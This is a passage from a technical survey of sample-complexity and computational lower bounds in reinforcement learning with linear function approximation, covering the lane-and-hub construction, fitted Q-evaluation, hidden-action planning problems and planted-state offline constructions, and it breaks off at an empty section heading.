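| 5 | 210 | 6,700 | 660,000 |
| 10 | 6,700 | 6.9 million | 66 billion |
| 20 | 6.9 million | 7.2 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |

Here the learner must estimate the coin's mean with high precision because the value of the start state is m^(H/2) times that mean, and the learner cannot find this value from the dataset any other way. In the two-chain problem, the learner needed high precision only because of its regression rule.

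The same holds for choosing a policy. Wang and colleagues add a first decision between a fixed reward of 0.5, which ends the run, and a move to the hub. The right choice depends on the version, and the wrong one loses 0.5. *A Tutorial* (2025) restates the result for policies that lose at most 0.5, but every policy in this construction meets that requirement, so the loss has to be strictly below 0.5.

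### Covering directions and covering states

Feature coverage holds at the hub because the hub's feature vector is a combination of feature vectors in the data. Concentrability fails because the policy visits the hub but the data never contain it, which makes C infinite. A single sample from the hub at any step would identify the true version, because the hub's rewards are fixed and differ between the versions.

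Without the linear features, the dataset would contain no information about the hub. Assuming that values are linear lets the learner infer the hub's value from the lanes, but it also amplifies any error that the lanes share. For d = 8, the prediction for the hub is half the sum of four lane values, so if all four are too high by 0.1, the hub's value is too high by 0.2. This can happen even when feature vectors have length at most 1, because the squares of the four coefficients of 1/2 add up to 1, while the coefficients add up to 2. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example, the corresponding coefficients add up to 1.2.

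*A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of coverage that detects the difficulty. It takes the best linear prediction of the next feature vector from the current one, applies it repeatedly from the start state, and checks whether the data cover the resulting vectors. The paper uses this measure for discounted problems, but the calculation also works for the hub. In the data, a switch always leads from a lane to the hub, so the linear prediction maps each of the first four feature directions to the hub's feature vector, (½, ½, ½, ½), omitting the last four entries, which are zero. Applied to the hub, the prediction gives (1, 1, 1, 1), then (2, 2, 2, 2) at the next step, while the true feature vector stays at (½, ½, ½, ½). Under Bellman completeness, the predicted and true vectors agree, and the new measure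 equals the usual one. Without completeness, the predicted vectors can grow without limit even though every true feature vector is well covered.

The dataset in the first hard problem is unusual. It contains transitions into the hub but none out of it, while a log of real runs would include both. Wang and colleagues show that the difficulty remains without this feature. In their second hard problem, the data come from runs of a fixed policy and include every state. This policy takes some actions at the hub, but never the one the target policy takes there. All rewards are fixed amounts at the last step, and the uncertainty lies in the transitions. The stated bound is Ω((d/2 − 1)^(H/2)), although the proof gives the larger exponent H − 2. This version assumes linear values only for the target policy. Together, the two problems show that errors in rewards and errors in transition probabilities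 can both grow exponentially, and that covering every state is not enough if the data lack actions the target policy takes.

### Least-squares evaluation on the hard problem

Wang and colleagues also analyse least-squares policy evaluation, which is FQE with linear features. Suppose d = 8, H = 3, and the dataset has 800 samples per step, or 100 for each lane and action. At step 3 the fitted value of each lane has a standard deviation of about 0.1. The error at the hub is half the sum of the four lane errors. Because these errors are independent, the hub error also has a standard deviation of about 0.1.

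At step 2 the regression for "switch" has the same target in every lane, namely the fitted value of the hub at step 3. All four lanes inherit the same error, and the prediction for the hub doubles it to 0.2. At step 1 the standard deviation is 0.4, for a true value of 0 or 1. With the same 800 samples per step, it would be 51 at a horizon of 10 and about 52,000 at a horizon of 20. In general, with n samples per step,

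variance of the estimate = 2 · (d/2)^H / n

The estimate is unbiased, and its variance is twice that of the best unbiased estimate, which would use the last-step rewards for both actions. So FQE fails here even though it is close to the best possible method.

Wang and colleagues first derive an exact formula for the error of FQE with linear features. It is a sum with one term per step, in which the noise from step h passes through h − 1 matrices, one for each regression between step h and the start. To bound the product, they introduce a number C_h for each step. Take the feature vectors that the policy meets one step after the data at step h − 1, and compare their average squared size with that of the data at step h, in every direction. C_h is an upper limit on the ratio. The squared error of the estimate is then at most a constant times

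(C₁ · C₂ · … · C_H) · d · H⁵ · √( d · ln(dH/δ) / n )

with probability at least 1 − δ.

For the policy that always stays, the hard problem has C₁ = d and C_h = d/2 at every later step. Their product is 2 · (d/2)^H, the same factor that appears in the variance above, so it grows at the correct rate, though the remaining terms are loose.

Wang and colleagues give two conditions under which FQE needs only polynomially many samples:

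1. Low distribution shift, meaning that the product of the C_h stays bounded. If every C_h is at most 1 + 1/H, the product is below 2.72 at any horizon. If every C_h is 1.1, it is 6.7 at a horizon of 20 and 117 at a horizon of 50.
2. Bellman completeness under the target policy, together with data that cover all feature directions.

The hard problem violates completeness. Suppose d = 8 and a linear function overvalues the hub by 0.1 at the next step. Its backup is then 0.1 too high at the hub and for "switch" in every lane. But a linear function that is 0.1 too high for "switch" in all four lanes must be 0.2 too high at the hub, so the backup is not linear.

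Wang and colleagues' theorem shows that their two assumptions are not enough for sample-efficient learning from a fixed dataset. Their conclusion that such learning also requires mild distribution shift or a much stronger representation goes further than the theorem. For instance, *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk and Weisz, 2024) gives a polynomial guarantee without completeness when the values of all policies are linear, C is finite and the dataset consists of whole runs.

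### Discounted problems, where the information can be missing altogether

*A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) uses only two states and one feature. State A leads to state B with no reward, and B leads back to itself with reward r. The feature is γ at A and 1 at B, so the weight θ = r/(1 − γ) gives both values exactly. The data contain only the transition from A to B.

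At γ = 0.9, the average squared feature in the data is γ² = 0.81, so coverage looks good, but the learner never observes r. Since r can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the value of B can be anywhere from 0 to 10, and no amount of data narrows this range. The transition from A gives only the equation γθ = γθ, which every weight satisfies, so FQE would return whatever weight it started with.

The two-state problem fails for a different reason than the lane problem. In the lane problem, the data identify the value but are noisy, and enough samples would remove the noise. The two-state problem has no noise to remove. It is discounted, so every step uses the same θ, which can appear on both sides of an equation and cancel. With a finite horizon, each step has its own weights and the last step has no successor, so full coverage determines the weights for step H, which then determine those for step H −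 1, and so on.

The paper presents this as a challenge to the common view that results for the two settings translate into each other by setting H to about 1/(1 − γ). It suggests that a finite-horizon problem needs something like the careful construction of Wang and colleagues, in which a negligible error grows step by step, and it leaves open whether the two lower bounds are essentially the same.

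Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett (2021), in *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, connect the two constructions. They show that discounted problems with dγ² > 1 form a hard regime. For any q between γ² and 1, there is a problem in which the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix is q/d and every method needs at least on the order of

d / ( γ² (q − γ²) ε² ) · exp( Θ(dγ²) )

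samples to estimate a value to within ε. Θ(dγ²) stands for a quantity that grows in proportion to dγ². At q = γ² the expression is infinite, which reproduces the two-state result. At q = 1, the best possible coverage, it is finite but exponential in the number of features.

Their problem is a stack of L levels, each with m lanes and a hub. Switching to a hub leads one level down, and the lanes at the bottom give the ±1 rewards forever. Each level needs its own m features, so d = mL, and the number of features plays the role of the horizon. Moving up one level multiplies the value of the hub by γ√m, where √m comes from the feature combination and γ from the discount. The number of samples is multiplied by γ²m per level, so m must exceed 1/γ² for it to grow.

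If γ = 0.9 and m = 4, each level multiplies the required number of samples by about 3.2. With the best coverage, telling whether the top value is 0 or 1 with 90% accuracy takes about a billion samples with 40 features and about 260 trillion with 80.

Chen and colleagues also prove that FQE succeeds with polynomially many samples if the next features are at most C times as large as the data's features in every direction, with C below 1/γ². Each round then multiplies the squared error by at most γ²C, which is less than 1. With the best coverage, C is never more than d, so dγ² < 1 is enough. At γ = 0.9, this condition holds only for problems with a single feature.

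*A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (Perdomo, Bartlett and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact condition for linear FQE to succeed in discounted problems. With unlimited data, each round of FQE multiplies the weights by a fixed matrix M and adds a fixed vector. FQE succeeds if every eigenvalue of M is smaller than 1 in absolute value. If any is larger than 1, the variance of the estimate grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Low distribution shift and Bellman completeness each imply that every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in absolute value, but neither is necessary.

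Perdomo and colleagues compare FQE with least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), which solves directly for the weights that a round of FQE would leave unchanged instead of iterating towards them. LSTD works as long as no eigenvalue of M equals 1. In the example with weights w and 2w, M is the single number 6γ/5, so LSTD gives the right answer at every discount factor except 5/6. In the two-state problem, M is 1, and they prove that in this case a broad class of linear estimators, including FQE and LSTD, fails even with infinite data.

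The finite-horizon lower bound applies to every method, including LSTD. If we treat the step number as part of the state, M carries weights from each step to the one before. Nothing remains after H rounds, so all the eigenvalues of M are zero. This satisfies the condition of Perdomo and colleagues, but M can still multiply an error by √m in each earlier round. Their error bound depends on the size of the powers of M, which is exponential in H for the lane problem.

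### Choosing the best dataset in advance

With d = 8 and H = 20, the lane problem has only 200 state-action pairs, and a dataset covering them all would make it easy to solve. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a well-chosen dataset of moderate size always exists. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2021) proves that in discounted problems there isn't always one.

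In this setting, an oracle that knows the whole set of possible problems chooses the state-action pairs for the dataset, but it doesn't know which of the problems is the true one. For each pair, the learner then sees the exact average reward and the exact transition probabilities, as if it had infinitely many samples. Even so, some problems require a number of pairs that Zanette summarises as roughly

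( 1/(1 − γ) )^d

The precise lower bound has an exponent of about d/2, and for γ = 0.99 and d = 21 it exceeds 13 trillion pairs. The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is in the base and the number of features is in the exponent, whereas the bound of Wang and colleagues has the number of features in the base and the horizon as the exponent.

In one of Zanette's constructions, each action is a vector a of length at most 1 with no negative entries, and it serves as its own feature vector. The true problem contains a hidden vector w of length 1. At the start, the learner can take a safe action worth 1/2 or choose any vector a. Choosing a leads to a second state with probability a · w/γ, capped at 1, and otherwise ends the run. In the second state the learner chooses a vector again. In one version of the problem, all vectors earn zero. In the other, a vector a earns the larger of a · w − γ and zero,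 which makes its total value a · w.

The two versions differ only for actions within a small cap around w, where a · w exceeds γ. At γ = 0.99 the cap contains only vectors within about 8 degrees of w. The oracle must choose the dataset without knowing w, so it has to place an action in every possible cap to be sure of covering the true one, and the number of actions this takes grows exponentially with d. If no action falls in the true cap, the data are the same in both versions. The learner must then guess between the safe action and a vector, and a wrong guess loses at least 1/2 in value.

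Zanette traces this to bootstrapping. The learner never observes the value along the direction φ(s, a) itself, but only the reward, which corresponds to

φ(s, a) − γ · φ(s′, a′)

If the successor's features cancel those of the current pair in some direction, the learner gets no information about that direction, however well the original features cover it. In the two-state problem of Amortila and colleagues, the current feature minus the discounted successor feature is γ − γ · 1 = 0. Zanette contrasts this with extrapolation, the multiplication of noise that makes the lane problem hard. With exact observations and a finite horizon, extrapolation causes no error, and backward induction can recover all the weights from d pairs per step, or dH in total.

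In the construction above, the optimal values are linear, but those of other policies need not be. Zanette proves an exponential lower bound even when the values of all policies are linear, in a setting where the oracle may choose state-action pairs directly instead of choosing policies that generate them.

The learner no longer needs exponentially many samples once it can choose each action based on earlier results. In the problem with the hidden cap, the transition probabilities depend on w, so the learner can find w with d well-chosen actions. It can then tell which version is true by taking one more action inside the cap. For d = 21, that is 22 actions instead of trillions.

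## A simulator with linear optimal values

A learner that picks each action after seeing the earlier results solves Zanette's hidden-cap problem easily. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, study whether such a learner always succeeds when the optimal values are linear. Their learner has a simulator and knows the feature vector φₕ(s, a) of every state-action pair in advance. One unknown vector θ of d numbers gives all the optimal values exactly:

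Q⋆ₕ(s, a) = φₕ(s, a) · θ

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The values of other policies need not be linear, so this assumption is weaker than the one in the problem with lanes and a hub. On every such problem, the learner must find a policy that loses at most δ from any state, where δ now stands for the allowed loss.

Weisz and colleagues prove two bounds. If the allowed loss is small, every learner needs at least

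min( e^Ω(d), Ω(2^H) )

queries on some problem. Least-squares value iteration, which is FQI with linear features, succeeds on all of them with about

H⁵ · d^(H+1) / δ²

queries, up to logarithmic factors. Both numbers can be exponential in the horizon, but for different reasons.

### How the error multiplies in the upper bound

With a single step, the problem is ordinary regression, and the number of actions does not matter. The learner picks a small set of state-action pairs, at most about 50 for d = 10, whose feature vectors point in very different directions, and averages the rewards it observes at each pair. The fitted value of any pair is a weighted sum of these averages. For a well-chosen set, the absolute values of the weights add up to at most √(2d), so if every average is accurate to within β, every fitted value is accurate to within β√(2d).

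Least-squares value iteration repeats this at each step from H back to 1, with bootstrapped targets. Let Eₕ be the largest error in the fitted values at step h. The targets at step h are then off by at most Eₕ₊₁ + β, and the same weights give

Eₕ ≤ √(2d) · (Eₕ₊₁ + β)

The amplification factor is at most 4.47 for d = 10. The corresponding sum of weights was 1.2 in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example and 2 at the hub with d = 8. If the class were Bellman complete, the average targets would be linear and the total error would be at most Hβ√(2d).

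The proof by Weisz and colleagues bounds the inherited error more loosely, with a factor of 2 + √(2d), which is 6.47 for d = 10. The error at the first step is then at most about 11,000β for H = 5 and 129 million β for H = 10. The number of queries grows with the square of these multipliers.

The paper's abstract gives the bound with d^(H+1), but the proposition has (2d)^(H+1), and the proof contains an explicit count with all its constants. For d = 10 and δ = 0.1, the three versions give:

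| Horizon H | H⁵d^(H+1)/δ² | H⁵(2d)^(H+1)/δ² | Explicit count in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 310 billion | 20 trillion | 5.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10 | 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |

The explicit count grows faster than the rate in the proposition because 6.47² ≈ 42, while 2d = 20. The tighter recursion above removes this difference.

These numbers are upper bounds, and the method may need far fewer queries on a typical problem. But on some problems the number of queries does grow exponentially with the horizon. In the problem with lanes and a hub, the evenly spread dataset is an optimal choice of pairs. Least-squares value iteration with that choice needs on the order of (d/2)^H queries, although a single query at the hub would be enough.

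One advantage of the bound is that it depends on neither the number of states nor the number of actions A. Kearns and colleagues proved in 2002 that, without features, a learner may need on the order of A^H queries when the number of states is unlimited.

### A search for one hidden action

The lower bound holds for every method, and its proof contains no regression. It starts from a geometric fact, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. A space of d − 1 dimensions has room for about e^((d−1)/128) vectors of length 1 that are nearly perpendicular, meaning that the inner product of any two lies between −1/4 and 1/4. Each of these vectors represents an action, and every state offers all the actions. One action, a⋆, is always the best, and the learner does not know which one it is. A run follows four rules:

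1. Playing a⋆ pays a reward at once and ends the run.
2. Playing any action for a second time ends the run with no reward.
3. Any other action before the last step pays nothing and leads to a new state, which records the actions so far.
4. At the last step, an action other than a⋆ that the run has not yet used pays 1 with probability at most ε = (1/3) · (2/3)^H, and otherwise 0.

When the horizon is long, playing a⋆ first is worth about 0.75. Any other first action is worth between 0.33 and 0.5, because the best continuation is to play a⋆ at the next step for a smaller reward. A learner that picks the wrong first action therefore loses at least 1/4.

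The optimal values are linear in the features, with weight vector θ = ε · (1, v⋆), where v⋆ is the vector of the hidden best action a⋆. The features must make this true without revealing a⋆. Weisz and colleagues scale each action's vector by a number that depends on the actions already played, and they compute that number by treating the action whose vector is being scaled as a⋆. The features are therefore the same whichever action is best.

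Until the learner queries a⋆ in some state, the transitions it sees are also the same for every possible a⋆. Only the coin flips at the last step depend on a⋆, and they almost always give 0. At H = 20, ε is about 1 in 10,000, and a learner that makes at most 2,850 queries sees only zeros with probability at least 3/4. If the learner also makes at most a quarter as many queries as there are actions, then there is an action that it leaves untried with probability at least 3/4 when all rewards are zero. If that action is a⋆, the learner misses it with probability at least 9/16. But a learner whose loss is at most 9/128 picks a wrong first action with probability at most 9/32, so it must exceed at least one of these two query limits.

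Having many actions does not by itself make the problem hard, since with one step the learner could estimate θ from about d pairs. With a long horizon, the rewards that would reveal θ are too rare to be useful, so the learner has to try the actions one by one. Least-squares value iteration failed at the hub for a different reason, because it did not query the simulator for information that was directly available. Here the learner would have to query a⋆ without knowing which action that is.

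The constants are small, so the bound applies only to problems with many features. At d = 10, the formula e^((d−1)/128) gives a single action, so the theorem does not restrict the cases in the table above. At d = 2,000 and a horizon of at least 36, the proof gives a lower bound of more than 400,000 expected queries. At d = 4,000 and a horizon of at least 75, the lower bound is about 2.6 trillion. With inner products of up to 1/4, the horizon-dependent part of the bound grows like 1.5^H. For it to grow like 2^H, the inner products must be at most 1/5, which allows about e^((d−1)/200) actions.

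In discounted problems with a discount factor of at least 2/3, the lower bound is e^Ω(d) because the tree of states can be as deep as the proof requires.

### Assumptions that change the answer

Small changes in the assumptions can make the problem easy or hard. In the table, "ordinary runs" means that the learner has no simulator and must start every run at the beginning.

| Optimal Q-values | Further conditions | Access | Data needed |
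|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly linear | Deterministic transitions and rewards | Ordinary runs | Polynomial |
| Exactly linear | Deterministic transitions, noisy rewards, few actions | Simulator | Polynomial |
| Exactly linear | Many actions | Simulator | Exponential |
| Exactly linear | Constant gap between best and second-best action | Simulator | Polynomial |
| Exactly linear | Constant gap, many actions | Ordinary runs | Exponential |
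| Approximately linear | Two actions, deterministic transitions and rewards | Simulator | Exponential |

Wen and Van Roy proved the result for deterministic problems in 2013. Their learner acts suboptimally in at most d runs, because each such run gives a new exact linear equation for θ and reduces the number of unknown dimensions by one. The hidden-action problem is deterministic apart from the coin-flip rewards at the last step. If those rewards were fixed at their averages, however small, d well-chosen queries would determine θ and therefore a⋆. Noise in the last reward is therefore enough to make the problem exponentially hard.

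When Wen and Van Roy's result was new, the obvious next case was a Q-function that is nearly linear. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that this case is hard even when the learner knows all the transitions and the values of every policy are nearly linear. They use a binary tree in which a single leaf pays 1, like the tree of Chen and Jiang, and give each state a random vector of length 1. Such vectors are nearly perpendicular. At each level, the vector of the state on the path to the paying leaf can serve as the weight vector, because its inner product is 1 with itself and close to 0 with all the others. If the largest error of this linear fit is e, every method needs on the order of

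min( 2^H, exp(d·e²/16) )

runs to find a policy that loses at most 1/2. For e = 0.1 and H = 20, about 22,000 features are enough for the second expression to reach 2²⁰, or about a million.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz later gave a polynomial guarantee for problems where the values of all policies are nearly linear. It does not contradict this result because it allows a loss of order √d · e, where d is the number of features and e is the approximation error. With 22,000 features and an error of 0.1, that loss is about 15, while the largest possible reward in the tree is 1. The exactly linear case was still open when Du and colleagues wrote, and the hidden-action problem settled it a year later.

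Du and colleagues also showed that a simulator is enough if the best action beats the second best by a fixed margin in every state. If the margin is 0.1 and the fitted values at step H are accurate to within 0.05, the learner can play the last step optimally by choosing the action with the largest fitted value. At step H − 1 it can then query a state-action pair, play on to the end, and use the complete return as its regression target. The expected value of that return is the pair's optimal value, so no error passes from one regression to the next. For d = H = 10, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 11 billion queries for a success probability of 95 per cent, compared with 2.6 × 10²⁷ for the bootstrapped version.

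The hidden-action problem does not satisfy the margin condition, because its values at the last step are exponentially close together. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) gives a variant with a margin of at least 1/24 everywhere, in which the probability of reaching the last step is exponentially small instead. Each state corresponds to the action that led to it. Any action other than a⋆ and the one just played keeps the run going with probability between 1/6 and 1/2, and otherwise the run ends. The learner gets information about a⋆ only by playing it or by reaching the last step, and a run that never plays a⋆ reaches step 20 with probability at most 1 in 524,288. Without a simulator, finding a policy within 0.05 of the best takes 2^Ω(min(d, H)) samples. With one, the learner can go straight to the last step.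 The difficulty therefore comes partly from exploration, unlike in the original hidden-action problem.

### How many actions the lower bound needs

The 2020 construction needs a number of actions that is exponential in d, and Weisz and colleagues left open what happens with few. Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, answered most of this question. They prove a lower bound of

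2^Ω( min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)) )

for problems with only about min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)) actions and deterministic transitions. The hidden object is now a corner of a high-dimensional cube, and the learner takes many steps to specify one guess. Each guess must differ from the previous one in at least a quarter of the coordinates, and the reward still available shrinks with every wrong guess.

For a fixed number of actions A, their algorithm TensorPlan needs a number of queries polynomial in (dH/δ)^A. With d = H = 10 and δ = 0.1, dH/δ is 1,000, so the bound is very large even with three or four actions. When only the Q-values are linear, the guarantee also requires deterministic transitions. The case of random transitions with a fixed number of actions remained open, and the later results below concern computation or rely on stronger assumptions.

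Another way to obtain polynomial bounds is to require a small "core set" of state-action pairs such that the feature vector of every other pair is a weighted average of theirs. Shariff and Szepesvári gave an algorithm with polynomially many queries for this case in 2020, as *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability* (2021) reports. Interpolating from the core set is an averager in Gordon's sense, so the errors do not multiply. In the hidden-action problem, all the feature vectors at the first step lie on a sphere, so none is an average of the others and the core set has to contain every action. *Linear Reinforcement Learning with Ball Structure Action Space* (2022) makes the same point about actions that fill a ball.

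*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and colleagues, 2024) restricts the dynamics instead. The learner can return only to states it has already visited, and the true Q-function only has to belong to the function class, which need not be linear. The paper proves that polynomially many samples are enough if some data distribution covers well the states and actions that every policy visits. The hidden-action problem violates this condition at the first step, because any distribution over k actions gives at least one of them probability at most 1/k.

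### Enough data but too much computation

A learner may need only polynomially many queries but still take too long to process the answers. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane et al., 2022) studies problems with deterministic transitions, a constant number of actions, and linear optimal values for both states and state-action pairs. Polynomially many queries are enough to solve these problems, but no randomized algorithm solves them in polynomial time unless NP = RP, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

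The proof turns a logical formula into a decision problem. Each state is an assignment of true or false to the formula's variables, and each action flips a variable in a clause not yet satisfied. The learner earns a large reward only by reaching a satisfying assignment quickly, so a good policy finds one. The learner can learn the whole formula from a few queries, but finding a satisfying assignment still takes a long time.

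In this first version, the final rewards begin to give away the answer after a quasi-polynomial number of runs, so the time bound is no stronger than that. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, make the final reward a coin flip with an exponentially small chance of success, as in the hidden-action problem. With three actions, the running time must then exceed

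exp( min(d^(1/4), H^(1/4)) )

up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This assumes the randomized exponential time hypothesis, which states that randomized algorithms need exponential time to decide whether certain logical formulas have a solution. The known algorithms take time exponential in min(d, √H). A second lower bound nearly matches the √H, but it requires at least H^(log H) features, and whether polynomially many features would do is open. If the rewards are deterministic as well, the problem takes time of order dH.

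Linearity for every policy is the main assumption that makes computation feasible with a simulator. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, test whether linearity for a large set of policies is enough. Their learner has a simulator and only needs to do nearly as well as the best policy in the set. When the set consists of policies that pick the action with the highest linear score, finding a policy within 0.05 of the best is NP-hard. When it consists of softmax policies, which choose actions at random with higher probabilities for higher scores, the task takes time exponential in roughly d^(1/3) under the same hypothesis.

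Two papers from March 2026 give efficient algorithms under stronger assumptions. *Frozen Policy Iteration* covers problems in which the values of all policies are linear, and it needs no simulator. Rewards and starting states may be random, as in many simulated control tasks, but transitions must be deterministic. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* also requires deterministic transitions. It addresses the Bellman complete case, where polynomially many samples were already enough given good data, but the known general methods had to solve difficult nonconvex optimisation problems.

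## A fixed dataset that covers every state

Every method fails on the lanes-and-hub problem, but its dataset never contains the hub, so C is infinite. When C is small, the data cover everything a policy can reach, yet FVI can still need exponentially many samples, as it does on the two chains, where C is 2. Other methods solve the two chains easily, so that example doesn't settle whether some method could do the same for every realizable class when C is small.

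Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that there is a family of problems on which no method that sees states only through the candidates' values can succeed with a number of samples polynomial in C, 1/(1−γ), ln|F|, 1/ε and 1/δ, where F consists of the optimal value functions of the family. They also showed why the usual proofs fail. Lower bounds in statistics often require the learner to identify the true problem among exponentially many. But a learner with a list of N possible problems needs a number of samples proportional to C · ln N, so a list of 2²⁰ problems adds only a factor of about 14. Problems with few states can't prove the conjecture either, because the learner can estimate each state separately. A proof therefore needs very many states, and enough possible problems that even the logarithm of their number is large.

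### A tournament between value functions

Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, found a method that needs only realizability, though it assumes stronger coverage than a small C. Their Batch Value-Function Tournament takes every ordered pair of candidates f and f′ and does three things:

1. It rounds the values of both functions to a grid and puts two state-action pairs in the same group if f gives them the same rounded value and f′ does too.
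2. Within each group, it averages the targets r + γ · maxₐ′ f(s′, a′) over the data.
3. It scores f by the root mean squared gap between f and these group averages.

The tournament returns the candidate whose worst score is lowest.

Group averages are averagers in Gordon's sense, so they cannot amplify the largest error. If the true function Q⋆ is constant within each group, it is the only function that the averaged backup leaves unchanged. Q⋆ is constant within each group, up to rounding, whenever it is one of the two functions that define the groups. Q⋆ therefore gets a good score in all its comparisons, and every false candidate gets a bad score when compared with Q⋆. Scores between two false candidates are uninformative, but they can only make a false candidate's worst score worse.

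Comparing two functions at a time keeps the number of groups small. With ten grid levels, two functions create at most 100 groups, while grouping by 1,000 candidates at once could create 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

On the two chains, each state gets its own group. Like Chen and Jiang's algorithm with the classes F and G, the tournament rejects the bad function because at step 1 the function differs from its own target by an amount that does not shrink with the horizon. But the tournament does not need a second class that contains the missing backups.

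The number of samples is of the order

C² · ln(|F|/δ) / ( ε⁴ (1−γ)⁸ )

where the allowed loss is εV and V is the largest possible value. Apart from the logarithm, this is the square of FQI's bound under completeness. For C = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, FQI's expression gives 4 million before constants and logarithms, and the tournament's gives 16 trillion. The method must also run through all pairs of candidates, so it is impractical for training a large class. Xie and Jiang suggest using it to choose among a few finished value functions, for instance those that different algorithms or settings have produced.

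The constant C in this bound is larger than the ordinary coefficient. It is the product of two numbers, C_A and C_S. Every action must make up at least 1/C_A of the data in every state, and for every state-action pair (s, a) and next state s′,

P(s′ | s, a) ≤ C_S · μ(s′)

where μ(s′) is the share of s′ in the data. Later papers call this pushforward concentrability. It applies to every pair, including those that no policy reaches. The tournament needs it because errors spread according to the grouped process, in which a state inherits the average transitions of its whole group. Probability can then flow to places where no policy goes. Xie and Jiang give a simple problem with a small ordinary C in which their method fails for this reason.

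### Planted states

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* by constructing a problem in which such states prevent every method from finding the answer. The proof uses discounted problems, but a horizon of three steps is enough.

At step 1 the learner chooses between a safe and a risky action. The safe action gives a reward of 3/8. The risky action leads to a state drawn uniformly from the planted states, a hidden subset of a very large set of intermediate states. A planted state leads with probability α to state X, which gives a reward of 1, and otherwise to state Y, which gives no reward. An unplanted state leads with probability β to state Z, which gives a reward of α/β, and otherwise to Y. Planted and unplanted states therefore have the same value, α. No policy reaches an unplanted state or Z.

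The problem comes in two versions:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| α, the chance that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| β, the chance that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of every intermediate state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Better first action | safe | risky |

The function class holds two functions, the true values in each version. Since the only real decision is the first, each function gives the correct Q-values of every policy in its version. The data consist of separate transitions, spread over the start state, all the intermediate states, X, Y and the state that follows the safe action. The coefficient C is 16. The data contain no sample taken at Z, so the reward there, which would reveal the version, never appears.

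Across all intermediate states, the next state is X with probability 1/8, Z with probability 3/8 and Y with probability 1/2, in both versions. At step 3 the two candidate functions agree on X and Y, so they tie in the regression. If FQI picks the function for version 2, it values Z at 1, and the average target at step 2 is 1/8 + 3/8 = 1/2, exactly the value that function gives to intermediate states. If it picks the function for version 1, it values Z at 1/3, and the average target is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, which again matches the function exactly. FQI therefore ends with whichever function it chose at step 3, even with unlimited data. The tournament has the same problem, because each candidate gives all intermediate states a single value and the tournament therefore puts them in one group.

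Other methods have to identify the planted states, which requires the same intermediate state to appear in the data more than once. For example, seeing a state lead to X twice is twice as likely in version 2 as in version 1. Matching the states that follow the risky action with samples taken at the same states also helps. But with a trillion intermediate states, the first repeat typically comes after about 2.5 million samples, and telling the versions apart takes a few dozen repeats.

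Foster and colleagues prove that every method needs at least on the order of S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states. When S is about a trillion, they show that any learner given 500 or fewer samples loses at least 1/32 on average in some problem of the family. The count of repeats suggests that the true requirement grows like √S. Either way, the number of samples needed has no upper limit, because S can grow without bound while C, the horizon and the size of the class stay fixed.

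The construction avoids both obstacles that Chen and Jiang found. It has many states, and the logarithm of the number of problems grows in proportion to S. With 1,000 intermediate states, for example, there are about 10²⁹⁹ possible planted sets of 500 states. Completeness fails because there are so many possible sets. In version 2, backing up the values from version 1 gives 1/2 to planted states and 1/6 to unplanted ones, so a complete class would need a separate function for every possible planted set.

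When transitions are deterministic, a small C and realizability are enough for sample-efficient learning, as Foster and colleagues note, because the learner can directly measure how far each candidate is from its own backup. The two chains therefore could not have settled the conjecture.

A learner that can act in the problem needs only about 30 runs, each starting with the risky action, to tell with 90 per cent reliability whether X follows that action a quarter or half of the time.

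### Data that a policy could have produced

One might object that no real log would contain states that no policy can reach. Foster and colleagues therefore prove another bound for data that come from a mixture of policies' visits. For any C of at least 64, there is a family of problems on which every method needs at least on the order of

min( S^(1/3)/(ln S)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1−γ)) )

samples. At C = 640 and γ = 0.95, each of the two exponential terms is about a million, so with enough states the requirement is about a million samples.

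The new construction stacks several layers of intermediate states. The risky action leads to layer l with probability proportional to 1/2^l. Unplanted states in one layer lead to planted states in the next, and Z can be reached only through the last layer. Every state is now reachable, but a policy reaches Z with a probability that shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. The data can contain Z just as rarely without making C large. A learner that has not seen Z's reward cannot evaluate the last layer, and therefore cannot evaluate the layer before it.

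Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the samples in this construction come only from the first two steps of a run. Those samples are enough to keep C small in a discounted problem, where a state can recur at any time, but in a finite-horizon problem the data would also have to include later steps. Foster and colleagues had also left open whether using whole runs instead of separate transitions would remove the difficulty.

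### When grouped states distort the process

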